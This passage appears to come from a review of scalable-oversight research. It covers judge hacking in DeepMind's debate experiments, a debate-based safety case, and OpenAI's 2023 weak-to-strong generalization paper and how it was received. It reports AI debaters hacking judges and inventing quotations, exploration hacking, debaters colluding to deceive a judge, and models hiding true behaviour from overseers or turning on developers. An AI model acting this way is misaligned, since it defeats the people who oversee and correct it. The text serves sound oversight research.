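Brown-Cohen and Kenton partly accept this behavior. They compare the ideal critic to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible regardless of the facts, and they care only whether the solver's first answer ends up correct and aligned. This is a reasonable way to train a solver, but it gives up the 2018 hope that honesty would be the best strategy for both sides. They also concede that the critic's tricks do not inspire confidence and that a word limit might prevent it from explaining a subtle mistake. A hundred words may be enough to explain a slip in a competition problem,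 but explaining an error in months of research could take far more.

Another experiment suggests that the judge was part of the problem. The team trained a critic with two different rewards, both based on the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong fairly well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

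Tests with a weaker judge give the 2018 proposal more support. The team stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to under 50 words. The baseline solver then hacked the judge very quickly. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more, bringing accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. The extra reply had made no difference with the normal judge. Debate relies on further rounds helping a judge that cannot settle the question alone, as they did here. However, the arguments were poor. The critic made up quotations, and the solver answered with capital letters and accusations.

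### When answers improve but verdicts get worse

A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but judge hacking worsened as the critic learned to raise spurious objections.

A solver can improve even while a critic misleads the judge, because the solver learns from differences in reward. Suppose an aggressive critic gets the judge to reject 60 percent of right solutions and 90 percent of wrong ones. The judge is wrong about most of the right solutions, but it still approves 40 percent of them and only 10 percent of the wrong ones, so training continues to favor right answers. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, all solutions would earn the same reward and the solver would have nothing to learn from.

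Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results partly to the tasks. The model used by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of its problems, and the judge could already grade them. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). DeepMind's harder problems left more room to improve at both solving and criticizing. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also used different models and training methods. They also agree more than their main results suggest, since DeepMind's critics hacked the judge too until the team limited the length of their critiques.

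Instead of training, Gould and colleagues (2026) used best-of-N selection, which takes less compute. A model produces many drafts, and the experimenters favor those the judge scores highest. According to the DeepMind paper, they found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but that optimizing the critic as well added little. In DeepMind's early trials, however, critics that did not train alongside the solver gave results no better than the baseline, and the team concluded that training both was essential.

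The disagreement matters because a fixed critic is much simpler to use. It may arise because selection can only pick from what a model already writes, while training can build habits that work on many problems. When DeepMind's team trained on a fifth of the data, the solver hacked the judge sooner. They inferred that tricks for convincing a judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. Best-of-N selection would not reveal this because it chooses the best draft for each problem separately, so its results may understate both the danger of judge hacking and the value of a critic that adapts.

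Systematic mistakes by judges are also a problem in theory. According to a summary by Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) show that such mistakes could let dishonest debaters win, and propose diverse juries as a possible remedy, because an argument that exploits one judge's weakness may not work on another. When Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury, a weighted vote among people after debate raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. With AI judges, no kind of jury significantly improved accuracy, even when the panels grew. That is discouraging for training, which needs far more verdicts than people can supply, but Carro and colleagues did not train debaters against a jury.

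### What a safety case would still have to show

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for thinking a system safe enough to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl and colleagues, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The company would train the agent through debate and continue training it while it was in use. It would then have to defend four claims:

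1. Training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium, where each is playing its best strategy most of the time.
2. At that point, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit, ε, while the system is in use.
4. A system with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

DeepMind's debaters stopped improving, as they would near an equilibrium. But a model would also stop improving if it avoided trying certain strategies so that training could not reinforce them. This is called exploration hacking, and according to the sketch, nobody knows how to rule it out. One suggested test is to freeze one debater and continue training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not exploration hacking.

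Debate also fails if the two sides cooperate to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect to start with models that are not misaligned enough to do this, and to train them in a way that discourages it. Their team tried instructing the solver to give wrong answers, and training overrode the instruction, with or without a critic. The team calls this a mild test because solving the problem was probably the easier way to win. A model with its own reasons to deceive might behave differently.

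The second claim needs a debate game in which honesty wins, and judges, or models of them, whose verdicts reward correct answers reliably enough. The judge studies address part of this. Elasky and colleagues say their study tests a narrow prerequisite, whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal about answers that a program can check. DeepMind's experiment shows that training on such a signal can work in one domain. But even at its peak, the solver got a quarter of the problems wrong, and accuracy alone cannot show whether a wrong answer came from lack of skill or from dishonesty.

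Obfuscated arguments also remain a problem. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to defeat them, but that method gives no answer when small changes in the steps' probabilities would change the result. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models in this kind of debate on tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions. DeepMind used a simpler game on competition problems, whose solutions are much shorter than the arguments that defeated the physics debaters at OpenAI.

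Human judges have weaknesses that a trained debater could learn to exploit. In some of the debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater used an argument designed to appeal to a cognitive bias. Judges of those debates sided with that debater in 121 of 196 written responses (62 percent). This figure is not the judges' error rate. Judges tended to be more accurate when they relied on physical evidence, though the samples were small.

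The last two claims depend on how the company uses the agent. The sketch assumes low stakes. If ρ is the most damage one bad decision can do and k is the number of decisions before the next round of training, then ρk must be small compared with everything at risk. For example, if a false result can waste at most two weeks of work and the company retrains the agent after every 20 results, it could lose up to 40 weeks of work between rounds. To limit the damage, the company would run the agent in an offline data center that it regularly resets. The low-stakes assumption is harder to accept if a single false finding could mislead the company about how to make its next system safe.

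Buhl and her co-authors said in 2025 that nobody could yet make a strong argument for alignment from their sketch, though they were hopeful that better techniques would change this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a different objection to alignment safety cases, including this one. Engineers in industries with a long record of using safety cases consider hazards throughout a system's life, but the paper argues that AI researchers tend to build their cases after development, to justify deployment. The debate sketch includes plans for training during use, but it concentrates on whether the agent is honest and includes less detail on how the company would find and reduce other hazards.

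## The 2023 weak-to-strong experiments

Researchers use debate to help a weak judge reach better verdicts. In weak-to-strong experiments, they leave the weak supervisor unchanged and measure how much a stronger model can learn from the supervisor's flawed labels. Training on unreliable labels, or on labels from another model, was already common, but in most earlier work the student was not much more capable than its teacher. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues published experiments that focused on students much more capable than their teachers.

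### The models and the tasks

The team used base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. All of them came from the GPT-4 family and shared its general architecture and training data. The largest, GPT-4 itself, took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

The "GPT-2-level" supervisor that the paper often mentions is a small model from the GPT-4 family with roughly GPT-2's ability. The series did not include GPT-2 itself, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Because the supervisor and student came from the same family, they had learned from the same text and differed mainly in size. A person supervising an AI system would differ from it in many more ways, and might make other kinds of mistakes.

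The first group of tasks came from 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and text sentiment. The team turned them all into yes-or-no tasks. For multiple-choice questions, the model received the question with one candidate answer and had to classify that answer as correct or incorrect. About half the right answers were yes, so guessing would score 50 percent.

The team split each dataset in two. The supervisor learned from correct labels on one half and then labeled the other half for the student. Its labels were probabilities, such as 0.7 for yes, reflecting its confidence. The student went through these examples at most twice, and the team stopped training when the student agreed most with the supervisor's labels on held-out examples.

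In the second task, the model had to write the best first move in a chess puzzle. The supervisor and student each trained on 50,000 puzzles, and the team tested them on another 5,000. GPT-4's original training data included many games between fairly strong players.

The third task was reward modeling, on the data OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The model predicted which of two replies in a conversation people had preferred. This was the closest of the three tasks to alignment practice, since RLHF relies on such predictions. The team measured only how accurate the predictions were and did not train an assistant with the resulting reward models.

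### How much plain training recovered

The simplest method is just to finetune the student on the weak labels, which means training it further on that one task. Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing of models, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered (PGR) | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
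| Chess | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the gap is small | PGR falls |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | PGR stays low |

The last column matters most for supervising systems beyond human ability, since the gap between people and those systems would keep growing. With the same supervisor, a larger student recovered more of the performance gap on language tasks but less on chess. Someone extrapolating from the language tasks alone would expect the problem to get easier as models improve, while someone extrapolating from chess would expect it to get harder.

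Burns and colleagues give two figures for how much of the gap plain finetuning recovers on language tasks. In their list of main findings, they write that GPT-4 typically recovers about half of it when a GPT-2-level model supervises it. Later in the paper, they give a median of about 25 percent for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Both passages give nearly 80 percent for the improved method, which suggests that they describe the same pairing and that the figures for plain finetuning are inconsistent. "About half" is a fair description of the largest students in general, but about a quarter is the better figure for the widest gap between supervisor and student.

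The gains in reward modeling were also small in absolute terms. In the version of the paper that Burns and colleagues published at ICML in 2024, the plot of these results runs from 60 to 72 percent accuracy. The whole gap was therefore at most about 12 points, and recovering a tenth of it would add about one point.

PGR also doesn't account for how well the strong model performs before finetuning, so it can be positive even when weak supervision makes the model worse. When the team tested the chess models without finetuning, some did better than the same models finetuned on labels from much weaker supervisors. Suppose a supervisor solves 20 percent of puzzles, the large model solves 40 percent before finetuning and 30 percent after finetuning on the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling model solves 80 percent. The PGR is (30 − 20) / (80 − 20), or about 17 percent, even though the weak labels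 made the large model worse.

### Why copying the supervisor gives a PGR of zero

A student that reproduced every weak label, including the mistakes, would be as accurate as its supervisor, so its PGR would be zero. To do better, it has to disagree with the supervisor, mostly on examples the supervisor got wrong.

Suppose the supervisor gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. A student that corrects 20 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes but gets 5 of the other 70 questions wrong scores 85, and agrees with the supervisor on 75. A perfect student would agree only on the 70 the supervisor got right. Agreement well above the supervisor's accuracy is therefore a sign that the student has picked up some of the supervisor's mistakes. The team often found this with plain finetuning, on every task and at every size.

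Burns and colleagues reason that with unlimited data the student should learn to copy its supervisor perfectly. Part of the effect may therefore come from stopping training before this happens. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data.

To measure the resulting loss of accuracy, the team used the correct labels to pick the best moment to stop training. On language tasks, this gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training, and 10 points higher than choosing the moment by agreement with the weak labels. For reward modeling, the improvement was about 5 points. The team calls this "cheating", because an overseer without correct labels could not do it. Picking the highest of many noisy measurements may also exaggerate the gain slightly. Still, the result shows that part of the remaining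 gap came from overtraining, which a better stopping rule might avoid.

Larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did. This surprised the team, because a larger model has more capacity to learn any pattern, including a pattern of errors. The team suggests that pretrained models may have difficulty learning the errors of smaller ones, at least from limited data.

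The team tested whether the type of error matters by creating sets of labels with the same accuracy but different errors. When they reversed correct labels at random, the student had no pattern of errors to learn and became much more accurate than its labels. When they instead reversed the labels of the longest questions, the student quickly learned the errors. In another test, they built supervisors whose answers the student could reproduce exactly, and the student barely improved on them.

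*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) supports this. It found that, across pairs of models, students gained more when their mistakes overlapped less with the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. This suggests that the supervisor gives the student some knowledge it lacks, as well as indicating which task is wanted.

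### The confidence loss

The method behind the best-known result gives the student some credit for trusting itself. In training, the loss is the quantity that a model learns to make as small as possible. Burns and colleagues added a second term to it:

L = (1 − α) · CE(s, w) + α · CE(s, ŝ)

Here w is the supervisor's probability that the answer is yes, s is the student's, and ŝ is the student's own answer rounded to 1 for yes or 0 for no. CE, or cross-entropy, measures how far a prediction is from its target, and α sets the weight of the new term. The formula is equivalent to training the student towards a mixed target:

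target = (1 − α) · w + α · ŝ

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.7, which rounds to 1. Plain finetuning would pull the student down towards 0.2. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so training pushes the student further towards "yes". The team started α at zero, so the student at first learned from the weak labels alone. They then raised α over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

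The extra term reinforces the student's confident mistakes as much as its confident right answers. On a yes-or-no task, one of the two models must be right whenever they disagree, so the method should help if the student is usually the one that is right. The results fit this. With small students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain finetuning. It also helped little or did harm when the two models were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse than smaller ones even with correct labels.

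With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80. On many datasets the student almost reached the ceiling. The student also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes and overtrained less. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, using correct labels instead of weak ones to choose when to stop training added only about 5 points of PGR, compared with 15 for plain finetuning. In a few cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on, as in the example above, where the student had 85 right answers and 75 agreements.

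The figure of nearly 80 percent is the median over 22 datasets for one pairing of models, so half of the datasets were lower. The plots label the datasets only with random numbers, for confidentiality, so readers can't see whether the method worked better on ethics, say, than on sentiment.

The method also relied on the datasets having equal numbers of yes and no answers. The team set the cut-off so that exactly half the examples in each batch counted as yes, instead of rounding at 0.5. Somebody supervising a system on real work might not know what share of its answers are right, though the team says it could estimate this share from the weak supervisor's predictions. The team reports that balancing made little difference for most model pairs and datasets but a significant difference for a few. Balancing is practical only when there are few possible answers, so it would not work for writing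 chess moves or code.

Other groups have found smaller effects. The open-source research group EleutherAI tried several methods, and only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of a consistent benefit. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports a slight gain on preference data with GPT-2 series models.

### Different methods for chess and reward modeling

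For chess, the team used a series of smaller steps, which they call bootstrapping. The smallest model labeled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labeled new puzzles for a third, which did the same for the largest. Each step used a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles. Plain finetuning had worked fairly well across small gaps, so several small steps could succeed where one big step failed. With bootstrapping, accuracy kept rising with the size of the final student instead of leveling off as it had before.

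For reward modeling, the team added a first step they call generative finetuning, in which they trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations and replies, without data on which replies people had preferred. They suspected that base models don't prominently represent what makes one reply better than another, and that this training would make that information easier to draw out with weak labels. The step raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. The ceiling model had the same extra training, so the comparison was fair in that respect.

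However, people or stronger models had written some of the replies, so the student may have seen better answers than its supervisor could have produced, even though it wasn't told which ones were better. When the team also used correct labels to choose the stopping point, PGR reached about 30 to 40 percent, a result an overseer could not reproduce.

| Method | Language | Chess | Reward modeling |
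|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | From about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap | Unsuited in this form | Did not work |
| Bootstrapping | Small gain in early trials | Clear gain, most for larger students | No gain in early trials |
| Generative finetuning | Left for future work | Left for future work | 10 to 20 points higher |

The confidence loss failed on the task closest to alignment practice, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge in OpenAI's post about the paper, and no method worked on every task. The team also tried standard techniques, such as averaging the model's weights over training, keeping only the labels the supervisor was most sure of, and rewording the questions. Most of these helped little or not at all, although the team had not tuned them all carefully.

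An overseer would therefore have to know which method suits a new task. The team could find out by checking their students against correct answers, but an overseer can't do that for work that nobody can check. Burns and colleagues describe the methods as proofs of concept and do not recommend using them in practice. Preference data also stayed difficult for years. Anthropic reported in 2026 that two researchers tuned four earlier methods for a week on a chat preference dataset and reached a PGR of at most 0.23, and that AI agents then raised it to 0.97.

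### How easy the knowledge was to draw out

A high PGR could mean that weak labels are a powerful way to supervise a model, or that the model hardly needed supervision. Burns and colleagues investigated this by testing few-shot prompting, which means putting a few worked examples in the model's input without training it, on seven of the language tasks. They used five examples for each task.

Small models did poorly when prompted with five labeled examples. For the largest models, five examples with correct labels worked about as well on many tasks as finetuning on a full set of correct labels. Five examples with weak labels matched or beat plain finetuning on weak labels, though finetuning with the confidence loss was generally better still.

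If five examples are enough, the largest models must already have been able to do most of the task and only needed to be shown what was wanted. This supports the team's explanation that weak labels draw out existing knowledge. But it also makes the language results weaker evidence about harder cases, such as finding a subtle security flaw in a program, where a few examples may not be enough.

An overseer who cannot check hard problems may still be able to supply correct labels for easy ones. The team tested this approach on chess by finetuning models only on easy puzzles labeled with the right moves. The models did well on the full test set, but on hard puzzles they were no better than the same models without finetuning, or slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well. Correct labels for easy cases may thus be an alternative to flawed labels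 for all cases, but not for every task.

In another experiment, the team trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the right answer from a base model's internal activations. It averaged 72 percent accuracy on a selection of the language tasks, compared with 82 percent for finetuning the whole model on correct labels. When the team first finetuned the model on weak labels, a probe trained on correct labels reached 78 percent, closing 60 percent of the difference. This probe also clearly beat the students' own answers after plain finetuning. Training on flawed labels can therefore make the right answer easier to find inside a model, even if the model still repeats some of its supervisor's errors. Training the probe still requires correct labels, and the team proposes looking for a method that doesn't.

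### The limitations the team described

Burns and colleagues discuss two main differences between their experiment and the supervision of systems beyond human ability. They call the first imitation saliency. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, since they learn from human text. A model with human supervisors might learn to predict the supervisors' judgments, including their errors, instead of giving its own best answer. The models in the experiment had no comparable practice at imitating smaller models, and the larger ones were worse at it.

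The researchers tested an extreme version of this problem by including the supervisor's answer in every question, so that copying it took no skill. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain finetuning and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, though students trained with the confidence loss still made real gains on several tasks.

This is the most worrying result in the paper, and it appears only in an appendix. The test exaggerates the danger, because real overseers would not write their verdict into the question. But it shows that with the same labels and tasks, the student can recover almost all of the performance gap or almost none, depending on how easily it can predict its supervisor. A future model may be able to predict a human supervisor fairly easily.

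The second difference is pretraining leakage. GPT-4's pretraining data probably contained simple science questions much like those in one of the datasets, so the student may have been recalling answers that people had written down. No future model could do this for problems beyond human ability.

To test for this, the team used image models. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the students were built on DINO models, which learn from images without labels.

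| Percent correct | Smaller DINO model | Larger DINO model |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (supervisor) | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| Student | 60.7 | 64.2 |
| Ceiling | 63.7 | 74.9 |
| PGR | 58 | 42 |

The DINO models were pretrained without labels, so finding the effect in them is good evidence that leakage is not the whole explanation. However, the task was to name the object in a photograph, which people can do themselves. As in the chess experiments, the larger student gained more in accuracy but recovered less of its performance gap.

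Pretraining does seem to be essential for weak-to-strong generalization in language models. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models, saved at different stages of pretraining. Students from early stages failed to beat their supervisors, and the effect emerged as pretraining went on. This fits both with leakage and with the more hopeful view that models form general concepts that weak labels can draw out.

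Both differences probably make the experiment easier than the real problem, so they weaken the paper's encouraging findings but not its discouraging one, that plain finetuning on human feedback may be inadequate for very capable systems. In 2023 the team wrote that such training "will likely scale poorly" without further work. They changed "will likely" to "may" in the ICML version. The weaker wording is more appropriate, because results on one company's preference data, with small models in place of people, can hardly establish what is likely for systems that don't exist yet.

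The team also disclosed that they had checked students against correct labels many times while developing their methods, which can lead researchers to keep whatever happens to work on their test questions. To limit this risk, they held out GPT-4 and about half the language tasks throughout the project, and tuned the methods' settings only on smaller models and eight of the datasets. Repeated checking alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gain from the confidence loss. But the team still had the advantage of knowing which general approach had worked on similar data.

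The experiments did not settle whether a reward model with a high PGR would remain reliable if developers trained an assistant against it. The assistant could learn to exploit the reward model's remaining mistakes, just as the solver in the debate experiments learned to exploit its judge. Burns and colleagues list this as a question for future work. Their wider plan assumes either that the knowledge they draw out will withstand such training, or that only a little such training will be needed.

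The plan also assumes that the first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately more capable than humans. The team suggests that the gap between humans and these models might be at most four orders of magnitude of effective computing power, which is narrower than the widest gap in their experiments. But nobody knows how to measure the gap between a person and an AI system in those units.

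## How the weak-to-strong results were announced and received

OpenAI released the paper on December 14, 2023, with a blog post by eight of its authors. Both cover the same experiments, but the boldest wording is in the post's first paragraph, the part people were most likely to read.

### Different wording for the same result

In that paragraph, Burns and colleagues claim that a GPT-2-level model can "elicit most of GPT-4's capabilities", coming close to the level of GPT-3.5. Elsewhere they attach conditions:

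| Passage | Result with a GPT-2-level supervisor | Conditions given |
|---|---|---|
| Post, opening | "Most of GPT-4's capabilities", close to GPT-3.5 | None |
| Post, results | Between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Language tasks, confidence loss |
| Paper, abstract | Close to GPT-3.5 | Language tasks, confidence loss |
| Paper, main findings | Nearly 80 percent of the gap | Language tasks, confidence loss |

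"Most" fairly describes the scores on language tasks. In a later talk, Pavel Izmailov, one of the paper's lead authors, gave an example in which the supervisor scores about 62 percent and GPT-4 trained on correct answers scores about 90 percent. Recovering 80 percent of that gap would bring the student to about 84 percent.

The word "capabilities" in the opening sentence is misleading because it extends a result about one group of tasks to the whole model. On the language tasks, GPT-4 only had to answer yes or no, so the experiments did not test whether weak labels could draw out its ability to write a program or plan a project. The team did test preference data, but no method recovered even half of the gap there.

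The post includes a correction in its results section, where the team admits that the method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data". The next sentence reports "signs of life" from two other approaches, optimal early stopping and bootstrapping. Early stopping of this kind needs the correct answers, and bootstrapping had not helped on the preference data, but a reader could easily take both for partial remedies. The post leaves out generative finetuning, the extra training step that did help on that data.

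The post also mentions only one of the two main differences between the experiment and the real problem: future models may find it easier to imitate human errors. It leaves out pretraining leakage, the possibility that GPT-4 had already seen people solve similar tasks.

In the paper, Burns and colleagues call their results "highly encouraging", but they also treat them as evidence that plain RLHF will likely scale poorly to superhuman models. These judgments are compatible because simple changes to the training improved on a poor starting point. The team is mostly encouraged that the research is worth doing. They express only a hope about superhuman systems: with much more progress, weak supervisors could perhaps draw out what much stronger models know, at least on some key tasks, and this may make superhuman reward models possible.

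The paper and the post were less consistent about the bad news. The paper's list of findings says plain human supervision "will likely" scale poorly, the abstract says it "may", and the post says it "could".

The summary chart near the start of the paper also makes the results look better than they are. It shows one language task, chess and the preference data, each with the method that worked best on it. The student is GPT-4 for the first two and a GPT-3.5-level model for the preference data. All of this is in the caption, but someone glancing at the chart would see three clear improvements and might not notice that no single method produced them.

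### What the researchers said in public

Collin Burns previewed the work in a talk a few days before its release, and his claims were more careful than those in the post's opening. He said that aligning GPT-4 as well as it was then aligned, using only GPT-2 and no people, would be a milestone but not a solution. He began to say that the confidence loss brought large improvements on all the language tasks, then corrected himself to about three quarters of them. He also said that reward modeling was arguably the task his team cared about more, and that getting strong results on it was still an open problem.

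Burns was much bolder about the research direction. He called it extremely tractable, with "tons of low hanging fruit", and said that alignment now felt more like an ordinary machine-learning problem than it probably ever had. The experiments support part of this well, since anyone with a pair of models and a labeled dataset could try a new method and score it. Whether a better score would mean progress on supervising superhuman systems depends on the analogy, which Burns said still needed work.

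Two people in the audience raised problems that critics would return to. One asked whether GPT-4 would have done better if the team had ignored the weak labels. Burns replied that prompting without examples was competitive for the largest models, but not for smaller ones. He expected prompting to stop working in the future but had no time to explain why. It was a good question because PGR does not account for how well the strong model does before finetuning.

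The other asked how anyone could tell, without an answer key, whether a model had generalized as its supervisors intended. Burns suggested looking for other ways of generalizing that fit the same training. For example, a set of labels might fit both "this statement is true" and "a person would believe this statement". If the two rules give very different answers on new questions, nobody should trust the model's answers yet. He described this as mostly future work.

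By February 2024, when Burns and Izmailov spoke to the OpenAI Forum, both the optimism and the warnings had grown stronger. Burns said the results made him optimistic about using neural network generalization for alignment, but were also evidence that existing techniques such as RLHF "probably won't scale to superhuman models". He recalled that RLHF had gone from a research idea in 2017 to an essential part of OpenAI's products, and said the team wanted to repeat that.

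The pessimistic half of this goes beyond the evidence as much as the post's opening does, since the experiments included neither human supervisors nor superhuman students. Izmailov was more restrained, calling the work a "toyish version" of the real problem and saying they still had no satisfying method for reward models. The pair also said that the models had to answer at once, without reasoning step by step, a limitation that gets little attention elsewhere.

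Leopold Aschenbrenner, another co-author, reproduced the post's bold opening on his own website without the limitations that follow it. On release day, he wrote on Twitter that superhuman systems should intuitively "know" whether they are acting safely, and asked whether weak supervision could "summon" these concepts. His tweet explains well why the research was done, but none of the experiments asked a model whether its own actions were safe.

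### Leike's reservations

The most skeptical of these public statements came from Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, which explained how the method might fit into OpenAI's plans. He pointed out that using the method on work that nobody can check means taking a "leap of faith on generalization", and said he was personally "not a fan" of doing so. A superhuman model would probably understand when its developers were relying on faith, so that would be a natural moment for it to turn on them.

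Leike preferred to combine weak-to-strong generalization with other methods. In one combination, people judge debates between AI systems, and the developers' most powerful model learns to extend those judgments to new debates. In another, developers train a model through scalable oversight and then check it with a separate reward model trained on human labels. He hoped that with enough different kinds of checks, a model would have to either be honest or lie with extraordinary consistency.

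The method doesn't have to work as well for this, since a check can be useful even if it misses some lies. But one of his proposed checks compares a model's claims with those of copies trained by weak-to-strong methods. If the original had reasons to deceive its developers and the extra training did not remove them, the copies might tell the same lies.

He also estimated how far the method could reach. His target was the first superhuman models, up to four orders of magnitude beyond human level in effective training compute. He called that figure a rough educated guess. Plain weak-to-strong training might cover only one of the four. Because work is easier to evaluate than to produce, evaluation might cover another one or two, and scalable oversight or other techniques would have to supply the rest. He put superintelligence much further off, at more than ten orders of magnitude.

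Leike's post also shows the term's meaning shifting. The paper's abstract describes weak-to-strong generalization as a phenomenon, but Leike writes of applying "our best W2SG technique", as if it were a method. Improving a method sounds more like progress on alignment than observing a phenomenon does. Many press reports also described the work as a method.

### The grants and the end of the team

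OpenAI announced $10 million in grants along with the paper. Burns had said in his talk that there would be $7 million in grants and more than $2 million in prizes for the best follow-up work, but OpenAI dropped the prizes and added that money to the grants. University labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for up to $2 million, and graduate students could apply for one-year fellowships of $150,000. The program covered research on aligning superhuman AI in general, though OpenAI particularly welcomed work on weak-to-strong generalization. Burns said in February that many thousands of people had applied.

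In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave the team behind the paper the goal of solving the problem within four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later, in May 2024. Improve the News' *OpenAI Dissolves Superalignment Team* described two opposing views of the decision, one that OpenAI had a strong safety record and the other that it was gutting safety work to release products faster.

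Neither the grants nor the team's closure is evidence about the method, because companies' decisions to fund research or close teams don't reliably show whether the ideas are sound. The grants may have increased the number of follow-up studies, but OpenAI decided to offer them before any outside group had tested the results.

### What the press kept and dropped

MIT Technology Review gave one of the more careful accounts. In the passages quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's In-House Initiative Explores Stopping an AI From Going Rogue*, the magazine called the paper "low-key" and the results "mixed", and said the announcement did not mark a big breakthrough. It quoted Burns as saying that if GPT-2 could supervise GPT-4, this "might be evidence" that similar techniques would let people supervise superhuman models.

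However, the magazine also reported that on language tasks GPT-4 did "20% to 70% better" than the smaller model that had supervised it. These figures cannot refer to accuracy, because Burns had put the weak model's score on a typical language task at a little over 60 percent, and a score 70 percent higher would exceed 100 percent. They are probably shares of the performance gap, which the paper reports in a similar range for plain training. SiliconANGLE's *David versus Goliath reimagined* (2023) repeated the claim four days after the release. The article was otherwise sober, noting that the student still had abilities its supervisor had not unlocked and concluding that this called into question whether a less capable AI could control a smarter one.

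Headlines varied more than the articles did. O'Sullivan (2023), in *OpenAI's Attempts to Stop Future AI Going Rogue Has Had Mixed Results*, described a "small breakthrough". BGR's *OpenAI's Plan To Prevent Superintelligent AI From Going Rogue Might Actually Work* had a more hopeful title, but the article warned that success was not guaranteed.

Gizmodo's *Ilya Sutskever's Team at OpenAI Built Tools to Control a Superhuman AI* had the least accurate headline. OpenAI had built no such tools, and no superhuman AI existed. Gizmodo also reported that training by smaller models gave higher accuracy than human training. The team had compared the students with their supervisors and with models trained on correct answers, which usually did better than the students. Much of the article is about the uncertain position of Sutskever, who led the team with Leike and had helped to remove OpenAI's chief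 executive a month earlier. The article did mention OpenAI's caution that it was not presenting the work as a solution.

Gizmodo made the more basic mistake of thinking the proposal was to build small AI systems to teach superhuman ones. In the experiment, the small model stands in for a person. Burns told the OpenAI Forum that he expected the eventual supervisors to be people, although developers could choose to use a weaker model.

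SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* made a version of the same mistake. It described a system in which the weaker model might block the stronger one's answers, but in the experiment the weaker model only labeled examples, once, before the stronger model's training. The article also quoted the line about eliciting most of GPT-4's capabilities but left out the limits on that claim.

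The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 in a glimpse into the future* kept more of the substance. It placed the resulting performance between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, called the method a proof of concept, and included the concern about RLHF.

Gizmodo, The Decoder and both SiliconANGLE articles left out the 80 percent figure. The text of OpenAI's post does not give it either, so readers would mostly have seen it in the paper. None of the four articles reported that the confidence loss had failed on preference data, though the later SiliconANGLE article said the student did worse on non-language tasks. All four also left out the difference OpenAI had named between the experiment and the future problem. The post states both points plainly, so the journalists were responsible for these omissions. The failure on preference data was the most important omission, because it was the post's best evidence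 against expecting the language result to hold for other tasks.

### Elicitation or alignment?

Specialists were less interested in the size of the gains than in what the experiment had tested. In the LessWrong discussion under *OpenAI Superalignment weak to strong generalization*, one commenter suspected that pretraining leakage was "doing a lot of the work". The commenter argued that if a few examples in a prompt could produce most of the gain, the model hardly needed finetuning and the weak supervisor was only drawing out knowledge the model already had.

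The paper's own prompting experiment supports this for the largest models. But Burns and colleagues would have accepted the last part of the description, since they wanted the weak labels to draw out knowledge the model already had and never claimed that the labels taught it anything. The disagreement is over whether knowledge would be as easy to draw out if no person had ever written it down. The team's image experiments suggest that leakage is not the whole explanation, but they cannot settle the disagreement, because they also used a task that people can do.

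A second objection is that drawing out a capability differs from making a system do what people want. GPT-4 had no apparent reason to withhold its best answer about the sentiment of a sentence. A model with its own goals might give its best answers on questions people can check and misleading ones elsewhere. Its mistakes would then be nothing like those of a student that had picked up its supervisor's errors. O'Sullivan reported that Sutskever himself thought superintelligent systems might hide their true behavior from people.

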